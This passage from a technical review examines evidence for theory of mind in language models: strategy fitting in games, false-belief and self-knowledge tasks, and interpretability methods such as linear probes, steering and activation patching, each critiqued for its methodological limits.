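$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,(P - p)$$

$P$ is 1 if the employer has just left the employee alone and 0 if not. The player shirks when $p$ is above a half and works when it is below. Game theorists call this fictitious play.

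A still more sophisticated player also predicts how the employer will respond to the employee's own behaviour. An employer who has just seen the employee work will expect more work and feel less need to inspect. This strategy, influence play, adds a term for that:

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,(P - p) + \kappa\,(Q - q)$$

$Q$ is 1 if the employee has just worked and 0 if not, $q$ is the probability of working that the employee thinks the employer expected, and $\kappa$ is the weight on this second-order reasoning.

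As an invented example, suppose $p$ is 0.6, but the employee works anyway and is rewarded because the employer inspects. The reward makes a reward learner more inclined to work again. With $\eta$ at 0.3, fictitious play lowers $p$ to 0.42, which also favours working. With $\kappa$ at 0.2 and $q$ at 0.25, influence play adds 0.15, raising $p$ to 0.57, so this player shirks. Over 150 rounds, many small differences like this can provide evidence for one strategy over another.

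Sohail and colleagues fitted each strategy to each group's choices and estimated how well it would predict choices left out of the fitting. The prediction step matters because influence play becomes fictitious play when $\kappa$ is 0, so influence play always fits the same choices at least as well. They also included a player who works at a fixed rate and learns nothing. Finally, they simulated the strategy that predicted best to see whether it would behave like the real players.

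### What the comparison found

In the table, "asked to predict" means the model was prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. The figures after each slash come from the simulations.

| Player | Best-fitting strategy | Rounds worked | Rounds switched | Share of maximum payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% / 35% | 46% / 48% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% / 32% | 53% / 43% | 53% |
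| GPT-4.1 | Reward learning | 5% / 59% | 4% / 9% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | Influence play | 47% / 44% | 70% / 69% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | Reward learning | 1% / 66% | under 1% / 7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict | Fictitious play | 40% / 34% | 39% / 40% | 50% |

The DeepSeek row shows why the simulations are necessary. Reward learning predicted DeepSeek's choices better than the other strategies did, but a simulated reward learner worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek worked in 1%. Comparing strategies by how well they predict choices identifies the best of those tested, even if none of them describes how the model chooses.

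For GPT-5, influence play reproduced the amount of work and the payoff but not the switching. This is a problem because in the human data a larger $\kappa$ went with more switching. Someone who worked at random in 34% of rounds would switch in about 45% of them, and GPT-5 switched in 53%. Second-order reasoning could explain the excess, since an influence player who has just worked has a reason to shirk next. A habit of not repeating the last choice could also explain it, without any reasoning about the employer. Sohail and colleagues didn't test for such a habit, and a player who had it could easily be mistaken for an influence player. An employer who inspects at random, whatever the employee does, could help tell them apart. A player who was tracking the employer's reactions should learn that there are none, while a habitual alternator would keep alternating.

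The results with the special prompt need more caution. The prompt has the model write down a prediction, which is the step under test, and a model that then chooses the best reply to its prediction will naturally look like a player who predicts opponents. The predictions weren't very good either. GPT-4.1 did better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse. DeepSeek's payoff rose from 36% of the maximum to 50%, which is what a coin flip would earn. Most of that gain probably came because DeepSeek stopped shirking in every round, which had made it easy to exploit. GPT-5's result is stronger evidence because nobody told it to predict anything, although it does reason in writing before it answers.

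### Opponents of different depth

Sohail and colleagues used three rock-paper-scissors bots that reasoned to different depths, for 40 rounds each. The simplest bot chose its moves from the record of past moves, without anticipating its opponent. The second treated its opponent as a bot of the simplest kind and countered that bot's likely move, and the third did the same against the second kind. To win, a player should reason exactly one step further than the bot.

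GPT-5 scored higher than people against every bot. It also did better as the bots became deeper, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek much worse. The strategy that best fitted people's choices uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the opponent's depth. The one that best fitted GPT-5's choices is similar, but uses a simpler rule to adjust confidence in each depth.

This is a poor reason to think that GPT-5 and people use different processes to play. The Bayesian strategy fitted GPT-5's choices just as well as its rival did, and ranked lower only because it has five adjustable parameters and the rival has three. It was also the best fit for DeepSeek, which played far worse than people. The comparison with people was also not quite fair, because the language models saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three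 seconds.

A good fit is still behavioural evidence. It shows that a model chooses *as if* it kept an estimate like $p$. Hu and colleagues' distinction between matching answers and matching computations applies to a series of 150 choices as much as to one answer. Sohail and colleagues accept that they can't give a mechanistic explanation, because the developers don't let outsiders examine these models' internal workings.

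### The curse of knowledge

Mistakes can be as informative as good choices. People's own knowledge tends to distort their judgements about what others believe, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom demonstrated this in adults in 2007, using a harder version of the Sally story. Vicki puts her violin in one of four containers and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four. Participants then estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Those who knew where the violin was gave that container a higher probability than those who didn't, at least when it now stood where the original container had been.

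A language model might not show this bias. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot asks in the title of a paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) whether language models have perfect theory of mind or are missing human biases.

In their editors' note, Alon and colleagues remark that cognitive scientists treat a bias as evidence of mental structure, while engineers treat it as a flaw to correct. Even if people's biases reveal how they reason, a model without those biases doesn't necessarily reason differently. Someone doing long multiplication on paper makes fewer slips than someone doing it in their head, though both may be using the same method. A model could show no bias because it takes the same steps as a person but is better at setting its own knowledge aside, because it has nothing to set aside, as Strachan and colleagues suggested for models in general, or because it recognised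 a well-known task.

A model's errors would be more useful than its correct answers for inferring its process. A researcher could write new stories and make them harder until the model began to fail. If its wrong answers tended to reflect information that it had been given and the character hadn't, that would point to a process with a humanlike weakness. A tendency to name the last container mentioned, for example, would suggest a different process.

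Some language models do make a similar mistake. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a game in which two players try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. Suppose a chef and a surgeon must choose from "oven", "scalpel", "knife" and "house", and neither knows the other's profession. The best choice is "house", because it doesn't depend on either profession. Most models did badly in this condition, usually because at least one player picked the word that suited its own profession. This looks like treating private knowledge as shared, though some models may have been staying in character.

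### Acting to create a belief

The games above reward a player for reading a partner correctly. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne task and asked models to produce a belief in someone else. In a typical goal, Olivia is in the cafeteria and believes the laptop is in the break room, but it is in reception. The model can't tell Olivia anything, so it has to move her and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

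Slater and colleagues built 600 such tasks from ExploreToM's rules. GPT-5 completed about 80% and was the only one of six models to outperform people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people, and the other four did worse. But people had an easier interface. They dragged characters around a picture because participants in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text.

Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story that achieved the same goal and had to answer every question about it correctly. These percentages follow from the published counts for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

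| Model | Answered every question | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the four models at answering questions, although it was by far the best at acting. Its success on one version of an item also barely predicted its success on the other. It passed both versions of 276 items, when about 269 would be expected if the two were unrelated. If GPT-5 tracked beliefs the same way in both versions, its results on them should have been more closely correlated. But the two versions may be hard for different reasons, since the questions concern a ready-made story and the acting version lets GPT-5 find its own route to the goal.

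Slater and colleagues don't rule out shortcuts. A model could create any simple false belief about a location by following a fixed recipe: show the object, remove the witness, move the object. The characters always go where the model sends them. People and models both did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, and worse when a task combined several goals. These shared weaknesses are only weak evidence of a common process, because hiding an event takes extra moves and a planner with no concept of belief would have trouble with the same tasks.

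The researchers also found that models' success rates varied more than people's across settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which might mean that models rely more on wording. The difference is small for GPT-5, whose success rate on false beliefs had a variance of 0.0017 across the five settings, compared with 0.0005 for people. With 88 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a variance of about 0.0018.

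### Knowing what one doesn't know

False-belief tests examine whether a model can recognise other people's ignorance. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) also tested whether models can recognise their own. The model plays a game set in a room where people put objects into containers, move them, and come and go. It is told which player will have to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer is given, the model may ask someone for information or tell someone something, for a half-point penalty, or pass without penalty. If a teammate has to answer but did not see the contents change, the model should tell them. If the model has to answer but left the room while others stayed, it should ask its teammate.

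Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without first reasoning in writing, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising what it did not know itself. Ten human players did about equally well on both kinds of task. Because they came from online groups for AI alignment, their results show little more than that people can play the game.

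Two controls help to locate the problem. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. In the other, the story stayed, and the models answered a question about it instead of acting. These are average scores for some of the more capable models, without written reasoning:

| | Acting on the story | Acting on the list | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
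| A teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The middle column shows that the models understood the rules and could choose the right action once they had the facts about who knew what. The last row resembles the gap between predicting and acting that Riemer and colleagues describe, but the 99.7% comes only from questions about false beliefs. In the action version, models often gave information to teammates who already believed the truth. A habit of assuming that teammates are mistaken would produce both results.

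The failure of self-knowledge is also partly open to question. A player who asks and then answers correctly gains half a point, after a half-point deduction for asking, while a player who passes gains a full point if nothing has changed. Asking is therefore the better choice only if the player thinks it more likely than not that someone has changed the contents, and the story leaves that unclear. The deduction can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did poorly when they only had to answer a question about their own knowledge.

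The tasks also differ in what the story tells the model. The story describes the switch when a teammate missed it, but has to leave it out when the player missed it, so the model must realise that something *might* have happened. The models may therefore have trouble with unseen possibilities rather than with reasoning about themselves in particular. A fairer comparison would have the player and the teammate leave together while their opponents stay behind, and then ask what each can be sure of.

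Ackerman's most direct evidence about process comes from making the stories harder in two ways. For models answering without written reasoning, adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect, but adding changes in what a character knew or believed lowered scores on the tasks about other players. A model that was matching the story to familiar wording should have no particular trouble with those changes, so this pattern suggests that the models were tracking who knew what.

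When models could reason in writing, the best were nearly perfect at judging what others knew, and some matched people at judging their own knowledge. But on the self-knowledge task, extra changes in what characters knew no longer lowered the models' scores. Ackerman takes this as a hint that the models weren't tracking their own knowledge step by step. They may have used a simpler rule, such as asking whenever they had left the room before the others.

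## Decoding beliefs from a model's activations

A model's choices can show that it behaves as if it kept track of a belief, but several processes could produce the same choices. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record its activations as it processes a story and try to decode the belief from them. Their usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact about the story from the activations alone.

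### How a linear probe works

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect stories, each followed by a statement, and label each text 1 if the character believes the statement and 0 if not.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activations at one place, such as the output of one attention head at the last token.
3. Fit a classifier to the activations and labels of most of the texts.
4. Test the classifier on texts from the stories held back.

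The classifier is usually logistic regression, which turns the recorded vector $a$ into a probability that the label is 1:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot a + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in $a$, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring the predictions close to the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. If $a$ held just two numbers, 1.0 and 0.2, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3. This gives a probability of 0.79, so the probe would predict that the character believes the statement.

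Researchers keep the classifier simple so that it can't do too much of the inference itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. Such a classifier could compute Sally's belief from a record of the words, even if the model had not. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the model must have done more of the computation.

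### Noor's belief and the real milk

An early study that later work builds on is *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024). They used stories from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each version with one of two statements about the pitcher:

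| Noor and the swap | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees it | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Sees it | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| Does not see it | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Does not see it | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

For each of the last two columns, they trained a separate probe on every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also probed DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. In Mistral, probes on many heads outside the earliest layers could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

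Luck is unlikely to explain that cluster of heads with accuracy above 80%. Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so a few useless ones will look good in any small test. But if 1,024 probes guessed at random on 100 texts, the best would be right only about 66 times.

The result for the real milk is less impressive. The Noor story mentions oat milk three times and then almond milk once, at the end. A probe could classify the statement correctly as true or false by detecting which milk the story mentioned last.

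### When a probe picks up the wording

Suppose a researcher labels stories only by whether the character's belief is false. Every false-belief story contains the words "does not see", and no true-belief story does. A probe that detects this phrase and nothing else will score 100%, even on held-out stories, because they contain the phrase too. Different stories would expose it:

| New story | Noor's belief about the milk | Prediction from the phrase |
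|---|---|---|
| Noor is in the storeroom during the swap | False | True |
| Noor does not see the swap, but her coworker tells her about it | True | False |
| Noor watches the swap but does not see the customer leave | True | False |

Zhu and colleagues' design guards against this simple version of the problem. Each story appears with both statements, so Noor believes the statement in half the texts with "does not see" and in half of those without it. Predicting her belief from the wording requires combining two features, because she believes the statement if it names almond milk and she sees the swap, or if it names oat milk and she doesn't. A linear probe can't build that combination from the two separate features. A positive weight on "does not see" makes it more likely to answer yes for both kinds of milk, when it should do so only for oat.

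The successful heads must therefore already combine what Noor saw with the content of the statement. The combination might represent her belief, or something narrower, such as "this statement names the first milk and the story contains 'does not see'". Because the stories share a template, testing on held-out stories can't distinguish these possibilities.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted a four-way probe, which sorted the texts into all four rows of the first table, but this probe lacks the same protection. If the phrase determines left or right and the statement determines up or down, the four rows are the corners of a square, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other three. The probe can therefore succeed by combining two separate facts about the wording, even if no head represents what Noor believes.

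The researchers found that the words that most affected the directions included those describing the character's desires and first actions, the swap, and whether the character noticed it. The directions therefore depend on more than one phrase in the template, but this does not show that they track the character's belief.

### Controls for a probe

Hewitt and Liang developed a way to check whether a probe is doing too much of the work itself. They studied parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might always have label 17. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

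$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task. But the neural network learns arbitrary labels almost as easily, so its success is weaker evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech.

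Selectivity has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random parameters, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor match for real language because a lookup table with no learned parameters could solve it.

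For belief stories, a comparable control might attach an arbitrary label to each character's name. A probe that could memorise names would do well on it. But this control wouldn't detect a probe that relies on the phrase "does not see", because that phrase correlates with the belief label in those stories.

Catching that requires new test stories. With held-out templates, a researcher fits the probe to stories about seeing and tests it on stories in which the character is asleep or gets a phone call. With equivalent items, the researcher trains the probe only on the stories about milk and marbles and tests it on the one about Ines's spreadsheet. The altered story in which Noor's coworker tells her about the swap is also useful, because it keeps the phrase but changes her belief.

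If a probe passes these tests, its success is hard to attribute to wording. A failure is more ambiguous, because the probe may have learned to detect "does not see" as the easiest cue in the training stories, even though the model also represented Noor's belief in some other way. Training the probe on more varied stories would help show whether this happened. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found that training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across domains, though they studied what models themselves treat as true, not what characters believe.

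### Twelve models and four changes of prompt

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used BigToM to probe six models from Meta's Llama-2 family and six from Pythia. They probed the final token's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

Probes decoded the true state with accuracy approaching 100% on the larger models and reaching 95% on the smallest, which has 70 million parameters. The character's belief was harder to decode, and became decodable only in the middle layers. The best probes reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B but only 60% on the similarly sized Pythia-12B, possibly because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Fine-tuning for chat raised the best accuracy by 20.0 percentage points in the 7B Llama model, 11.2 in the 13B and 5.0 in the 70B.

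Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more weights to fit, so the trend with size could come from the probes rather than the models. In one of two controls for this, Bortoletto and colleagues compressed the activations to between 2 and 1,000 dimensions before fitting the probes. The probes kept most of their accuracy with much shorter vectors, so the number of weights probably doesn't explain the results.

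In the other control, they shuffled the labels at random, and accuracy fell to chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because after shuffling, nothing in the training texts helps to predict the test labels, and even a very flexible probe should score at chance. Hewitt and Liang's labels were also arbitrary, but each word kept the same label, so a probe could succeed by memorising them. The researchers conclude that the probes captured structured beliefs rather than spurious correlations, but neither control would detect a cue in the wording that correlates with the real labels.

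The layer-by-layer results count against the simplest cue, a single phrase that gives away the character's belief. In the early layers, probes for that belief scored below chance, apparently because they overfitted, and at chance when the researchers cut their training short. The true state was already decodable in those layers, so information from the story had reached the final token. If a single phrase gave away the character's belief, that belief should have been decodable there too.

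The researchers then changed the prompts:

| Change | Accuracy for the character's belief |
|---|---|
| Put ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| Add an unrelated statement from another story | Lower in all models |
| Begin the statement with "In the end" | Generally lower |
| State the character's initial belief in the story | Higher |

Accuracy for the true state stayed high throughout, at around 95% with the unrelated statement. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent the true state robustly and other people's beliefs less so. Part of the drop may come from the probe reading the final token, which in the published example belongs to the unrelated statement, a sentence about a water valve. But the probe still decoded the true state accurately after the same change, so position can't be the whole explanation.

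### Videos and negotiations

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended probing to models that process video. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 video-text pairs in which two agents move between three rooms on a small grid and can't see through closed doors. Every story has a true-belief and a false-belief version. The researchers fitted a probe to each attention head in LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, using 148 samples separate from the 500 in the main test. In LLaVA-Next-Video, the probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards distinguished correct from incorrect accounts of the main character's beliefs.

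However, an input counted as correct only if it had both the right perspective and the right conclusion about the belief. A probe could therefore reject some incorrect inputs by detecting a wrong perspective, without any information about the belief. The sample is also small. A quarter of 148 is 37, and if each sample supplied one example, the best of a thousand probes that guessed at random would get about three quarters of those 37 right. The highest-scoring heads need testing on new clips before anyone relies on them.

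*Beyond Words* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used conversations between people instead of constructed stories. In one set, two people divide food, water and firewood for a trip, and the task is to decode from the activations of LLaMA-3 models what each person wants. Linear probes identified both people's preferences correctly in only 2–5% of the dialogues. If the label is the order in which a person ranks the three items, guessing would get both right about 3% of the time, so the probes did about as well as chance.

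The researchers also trained a second language model to answer questions about a dialogue using the first model's activations for every token. This decoder correctly identified what both people wanted in up to 46% of dialogues. That could mean that the information was present in a form a linear probe can't extract, or spread over tokens the probe wasn't given. But the decoder is itself a language model, an extreme case of the flexible probe that Hewitt and Liang warned about, and it might have inferred what people wanted from a record of what they said. In a second set of conversations, about the price of used goods, linear probes did better and explained up to 62% of the variation in the prices people offered.

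### Information that is available but not used

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a label in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses this information to answer, which is one of the criteria for representation.

Bortoletto and colleagues decoded the character's belief from Llama-2-7B-chat's activations with over 80% accuracy. But when they asked the model two-option questions, it answered correctly on 56% of true-belief stories and 56% of false-belief stories. It got both versions of the same story right 55% of the time, so it must have gotten both wrong 43% of the time. In Noor's story, that would mean answering "oat milk" when she saw the swap and "almond milk" when she didn't.

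Even a careless way of tracking beliefs should not do that so often, but always choosing the same letter would if the correct letter is usually the same in both versions. Four other models scored exactly 44% on all of these measures, the score that always choosing the other letter would produce. The information in Llama-2-7B-chat's activations apparently had little effect on its answers.

The comparison is imperfect because the probes and the answers come from different prompts. The texts for the probes ended with a statement and contained no question. A model might combine what Noor saw with a statement about milk when reading that statement, but fail to do so when choosing between two options.

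A model may represent a belief that a probe fails to decode. A linear probe at the last token can miss information that the model stores elsewhere or in a more complicated form. Jafari and colleagues' linear probes failed on negotiations, but the models may still have had information about what people wanted.

### Steering along a decoded direction

To look for an effect on answers, researchers can change the activations. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the activations as the model runs. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from the weights of their probes. Bortoletto and colleagues mainly used a method that needs no probe. They paired each story with a correct and an incorrect answer and averaged the difference in activations over $N$ stories:

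$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{correct}} - a_i^{\text{incorrect}}\right)$$

They then added $\alpha v$ to the activations at one layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

A better score after steering doesn't necessarily mean the model tracks beliefs better. Suppose the steering vector just makes "oat milk" more likely. The model will then get more false-belief stories right, because Noor wrongly expects oat milk in those, but it will get more true-belief stories wrong. A test with only false-belief stories would show a large improvement.

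The control is to test both versions of each story and count how often the model gets both right. A push towards one answer can't raise that figure much, because the two versions have different answers. It is also useful to know how often the model gets *exactly one* version right, which usually means that it gave the same answer whatever the character saw. That share is the true-belief score plus the false-belief score, minus twice the score for both. The last column below comes from this calculation:

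| Model | True belief | False belief | Both right | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before steering | 95% | 33% | 31% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-7B, before steering | 73% | 47% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% | 61% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, before steering | 84% | 56% | 47% | 46% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, steered | 97% | 94% | 91% | 9% |

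Zhu and colleagues tested DeepSeek and Mistral, and Bortoletto and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B-chat. DeepSeek's false-belief score rose by 27 points, but it got both versions right no more often than before, because steering mostly pushed it towards one answer. Mistral's improvement is more convincing, although it also lost ten points on true beliefs. Llama-2-13B-chat improved on every measure and nearly stopped giving the same answer to both versions.

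Mistral's result still doesn't show that the model was using the belief the probes decoded. The effective direction came from the four-way probe, which could have succeeded on wording alone. When Zhu and colleagues used the direction from the probe for the character's belief, Mistral's false-belief score went from 33% to 30%, and a random direction left it at 33%. They suggest that a stronger signal about the true state outweighed the change. Alternatively, the model may not use that direction.

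Some of Bortoletto and colleagues' gains are less clear than the one in the table. For many models, the strength and layer of the steering differ between the true-belief, false-belief and combined scores, so no single steered model achieved all three. Llama-2-13B-chat used the same settings for all three on this task. In Pythia-12B, the share of stories with both versions right rose from 44% to 54%, which is close to what a change in the answer letter the model chooses most often would produce. The paper also reports a control in which a harmless event replaces the swap, but its scores match the true-belief scores exactly for all 12 models, before and after steering. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the control shouldn't count as separate evidence until someone explains the match.

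In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on 1,000 two-option false-belief items from 32.5% to 46.7%, which is still worse than guessing. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it must also have spoiled 75. Weakening the model's preference for the true state, or just making its choices more random, could produce this result. Chulo and Joshi compared the model before and after steering, using probes for 45 mental activities, and concluded that emotional understanding underlies success at theory of mind. But the test had no true-belief stories, so it isn't clear that the steered model succeeded at theory of mind.

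Another check is to ask the model about the world itself. Steering that changes its answer about where Noor *thinks* the oat milk is should not change its answer about what is really in the pitcher. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports activations that fail this check, because changing them affected answers about reality as strongly as answers about belief. Even a direction that passes might not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that directions taken from stories about outdated photographs shifted answers about beliefs as much as directions taken from belief stories did.

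## Swapping activations to find how a model tracks beliefs

Steering a model along a direction can change its answers even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Activation patching is more controlled. Researchers copy an activation from the model's run on one story into its run on another, then check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis about the model predicts.

### Patching a pair of stories

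Take the usual Sally story, where the answer is "basket", and a second one in which she stays and watches, where it is "box". A patching experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the second story and save its activations.
2. Run it on the first story, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the answer.

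If the answer switches from "basket" to "box", the activation at that point affects the answer. A probe can't show this, since it only reads activations. Repeating the swap at every layer and token shows where in the model the difference between the two stories affects the answer.

A switch to "box" does not show what the activation carried. In the last layer, the final token's activation determines the next word, so copying it will always produce "box", however the model arrived at that answer. Researchers therefore choose pairs of stories for which different hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose the second story is instead about Omar, who watches someone move his phone from a drawer to a coat. If the copied activation carries the answer itself, the model should say that Sally will look in the coat. If it carries something more abstract, such as "use the latest location", the model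 should say "box", a word that never appears in Omar's story.

Probing a model's activations and swapping them can give different results about where a belief matters. In the test passages in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, one sentence says that Anna believes a cup is blue, and another says that it is really red. In one model, a probe at the colour words identified with perfect accuracy which sentence a colour came from. But when the researchers swapped the part of those activations that controls the colour, answers about reality changed almost as much as answers about belief.

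The researchers decided between the two by testing a different part of the activations, at the end of the question. They copied that part from a passage about another object in another colour. The models then answered with the colour Anna believed the cup was instead of its real colour, and never with the colour from the other passage. Removing that part from an otherwise normal run of one model cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

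### Order labels and lookbacks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching to reconstruct how a model answers questions about two characters. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. It should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla.

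The researchers propose that the model relies on a pattern they call a lookback, in which it copies the same piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the stored content. The other, the pointer, sits at a later token where the model needs that content. Attention heads at the later token match the pointer to the address and fetch the content. The copies work like the two halves of a numbered cloakroom ticket, one pinned to a coat and the other held by its owner. The number doesn't describe the coat, but matching the halves retrieves it. This arrangement suits a system that reads text in order, because the question comes only after the story.

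For the question about Bob and the bottle, the proposed steps are:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the activations at the word "beer", beside beer's own label. It does the same for Carla and the cup at "coffee". This step binds each drink to a person and a container.
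3. The question names Bob and the bottle, so their labels reach the last token of the prompt. They match the labels stored at "beer", and the model retrieves the label "first drink", but not yet the word.
4. The label "first drink" matches its other copy at "beer", and the model retrieves the word itself.

By patching at every layer, Prakash and colleagues located these steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers:

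| Layers | Token | Information there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their order labels |
| 33–38 | The two drinks | Labels for the drink, its container and its character |
| 34–52 | Last token of the prompt | Label of the correct drink |
| After 56 | Last token of the prompt | The drink itself |

One experiment tested the claim that the model makes two copies of the labels. The researchers copied the activations at the characters and containers from a second story, in which Carla and her cup come first, into the original story. The answer switched to the other drink when they held the activations at the drinks fixed, but no longer switched reliably when they let those activations update. As in the cloakroom analogy, the owner gets the wrong coat if someone renumbers only the owner's half of the ticket, but the right coat if someone renumbers both halves.

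### An answer that is correct in neither story

The most striking test concerns the last two steps. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original story, the answer is coffee, the second drink. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is the first drink. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the tea story into the original.

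If that activation carries the word "tea", the patched model should answer "tea". If it carries the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer". That answer would be wrong for both stories, since Carla's cup holds coffee in the original and tea in the other.

Both outcomes occurred, but at different layers. After layer 56, the patch produced "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently produced "beer". So the activation at those middle layers carried something the rest of the model used to find an answer in the current story, rather than carrying the other story's answer.

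With only two drinks, though, any disturbance that stopped the model from answering "coffee" might lead it to answer "beer" simply because no other drink was left. This is less likely in a version with three characters, three containers and three drinks, where two other drinks remain. Prakash and colleagues ran this version on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same lookbacks. The result covers only stories without statements about who can see whom, because none of their three models could consistently solve three-character stories with such statements.

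### When one character can watch another

Adding a sentence that says Bob can observe Carla's actions should change the answer about Bob and the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model makes this change using a third lookback. The model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy at that sentence and sends another to the tokens that follow. When the two copies match, the later tokens retrieve information about Carla.

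To test this, they patched from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't:

| Activations replaced | Layers at which "unknown" changed to the drink |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but making both together did. This is expected from a lookback, because replacing only one half of the ticket leaves the halves mismatched. If the model had instead moved the information forward from one place to the other, at least one single swap should have worked at every layer, unless the move was spread over several layers. The researchers are less sure what the later tokens retrieve, but they speculate that it is Carla's order label, which would let the model look up what she did.

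### What the lookback account covers

Prakash and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with similar results. They chose their three models because each scored above 80% both with and without statements about who could see whom. Many other models did much worse. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% without such statements and 9% with them. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. The account therefore describes how these models succeed, and it may not explain their mistakes or the behaviour of weaker models.

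The prompt also stated that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, and that "unknown" is the right answer otherwise. As with SimToM, the researchers supplied the key idea. Nobody in these stories changes a drink after it is poured, so a character's belief is either correct or missing, but never false. The question "What did Bob put in the bottle?" therefore has the same answer as the question about his belief, and the model could use the same order labels to answer both. Only the visibility lookback deals with what a character has had a chance to find out.

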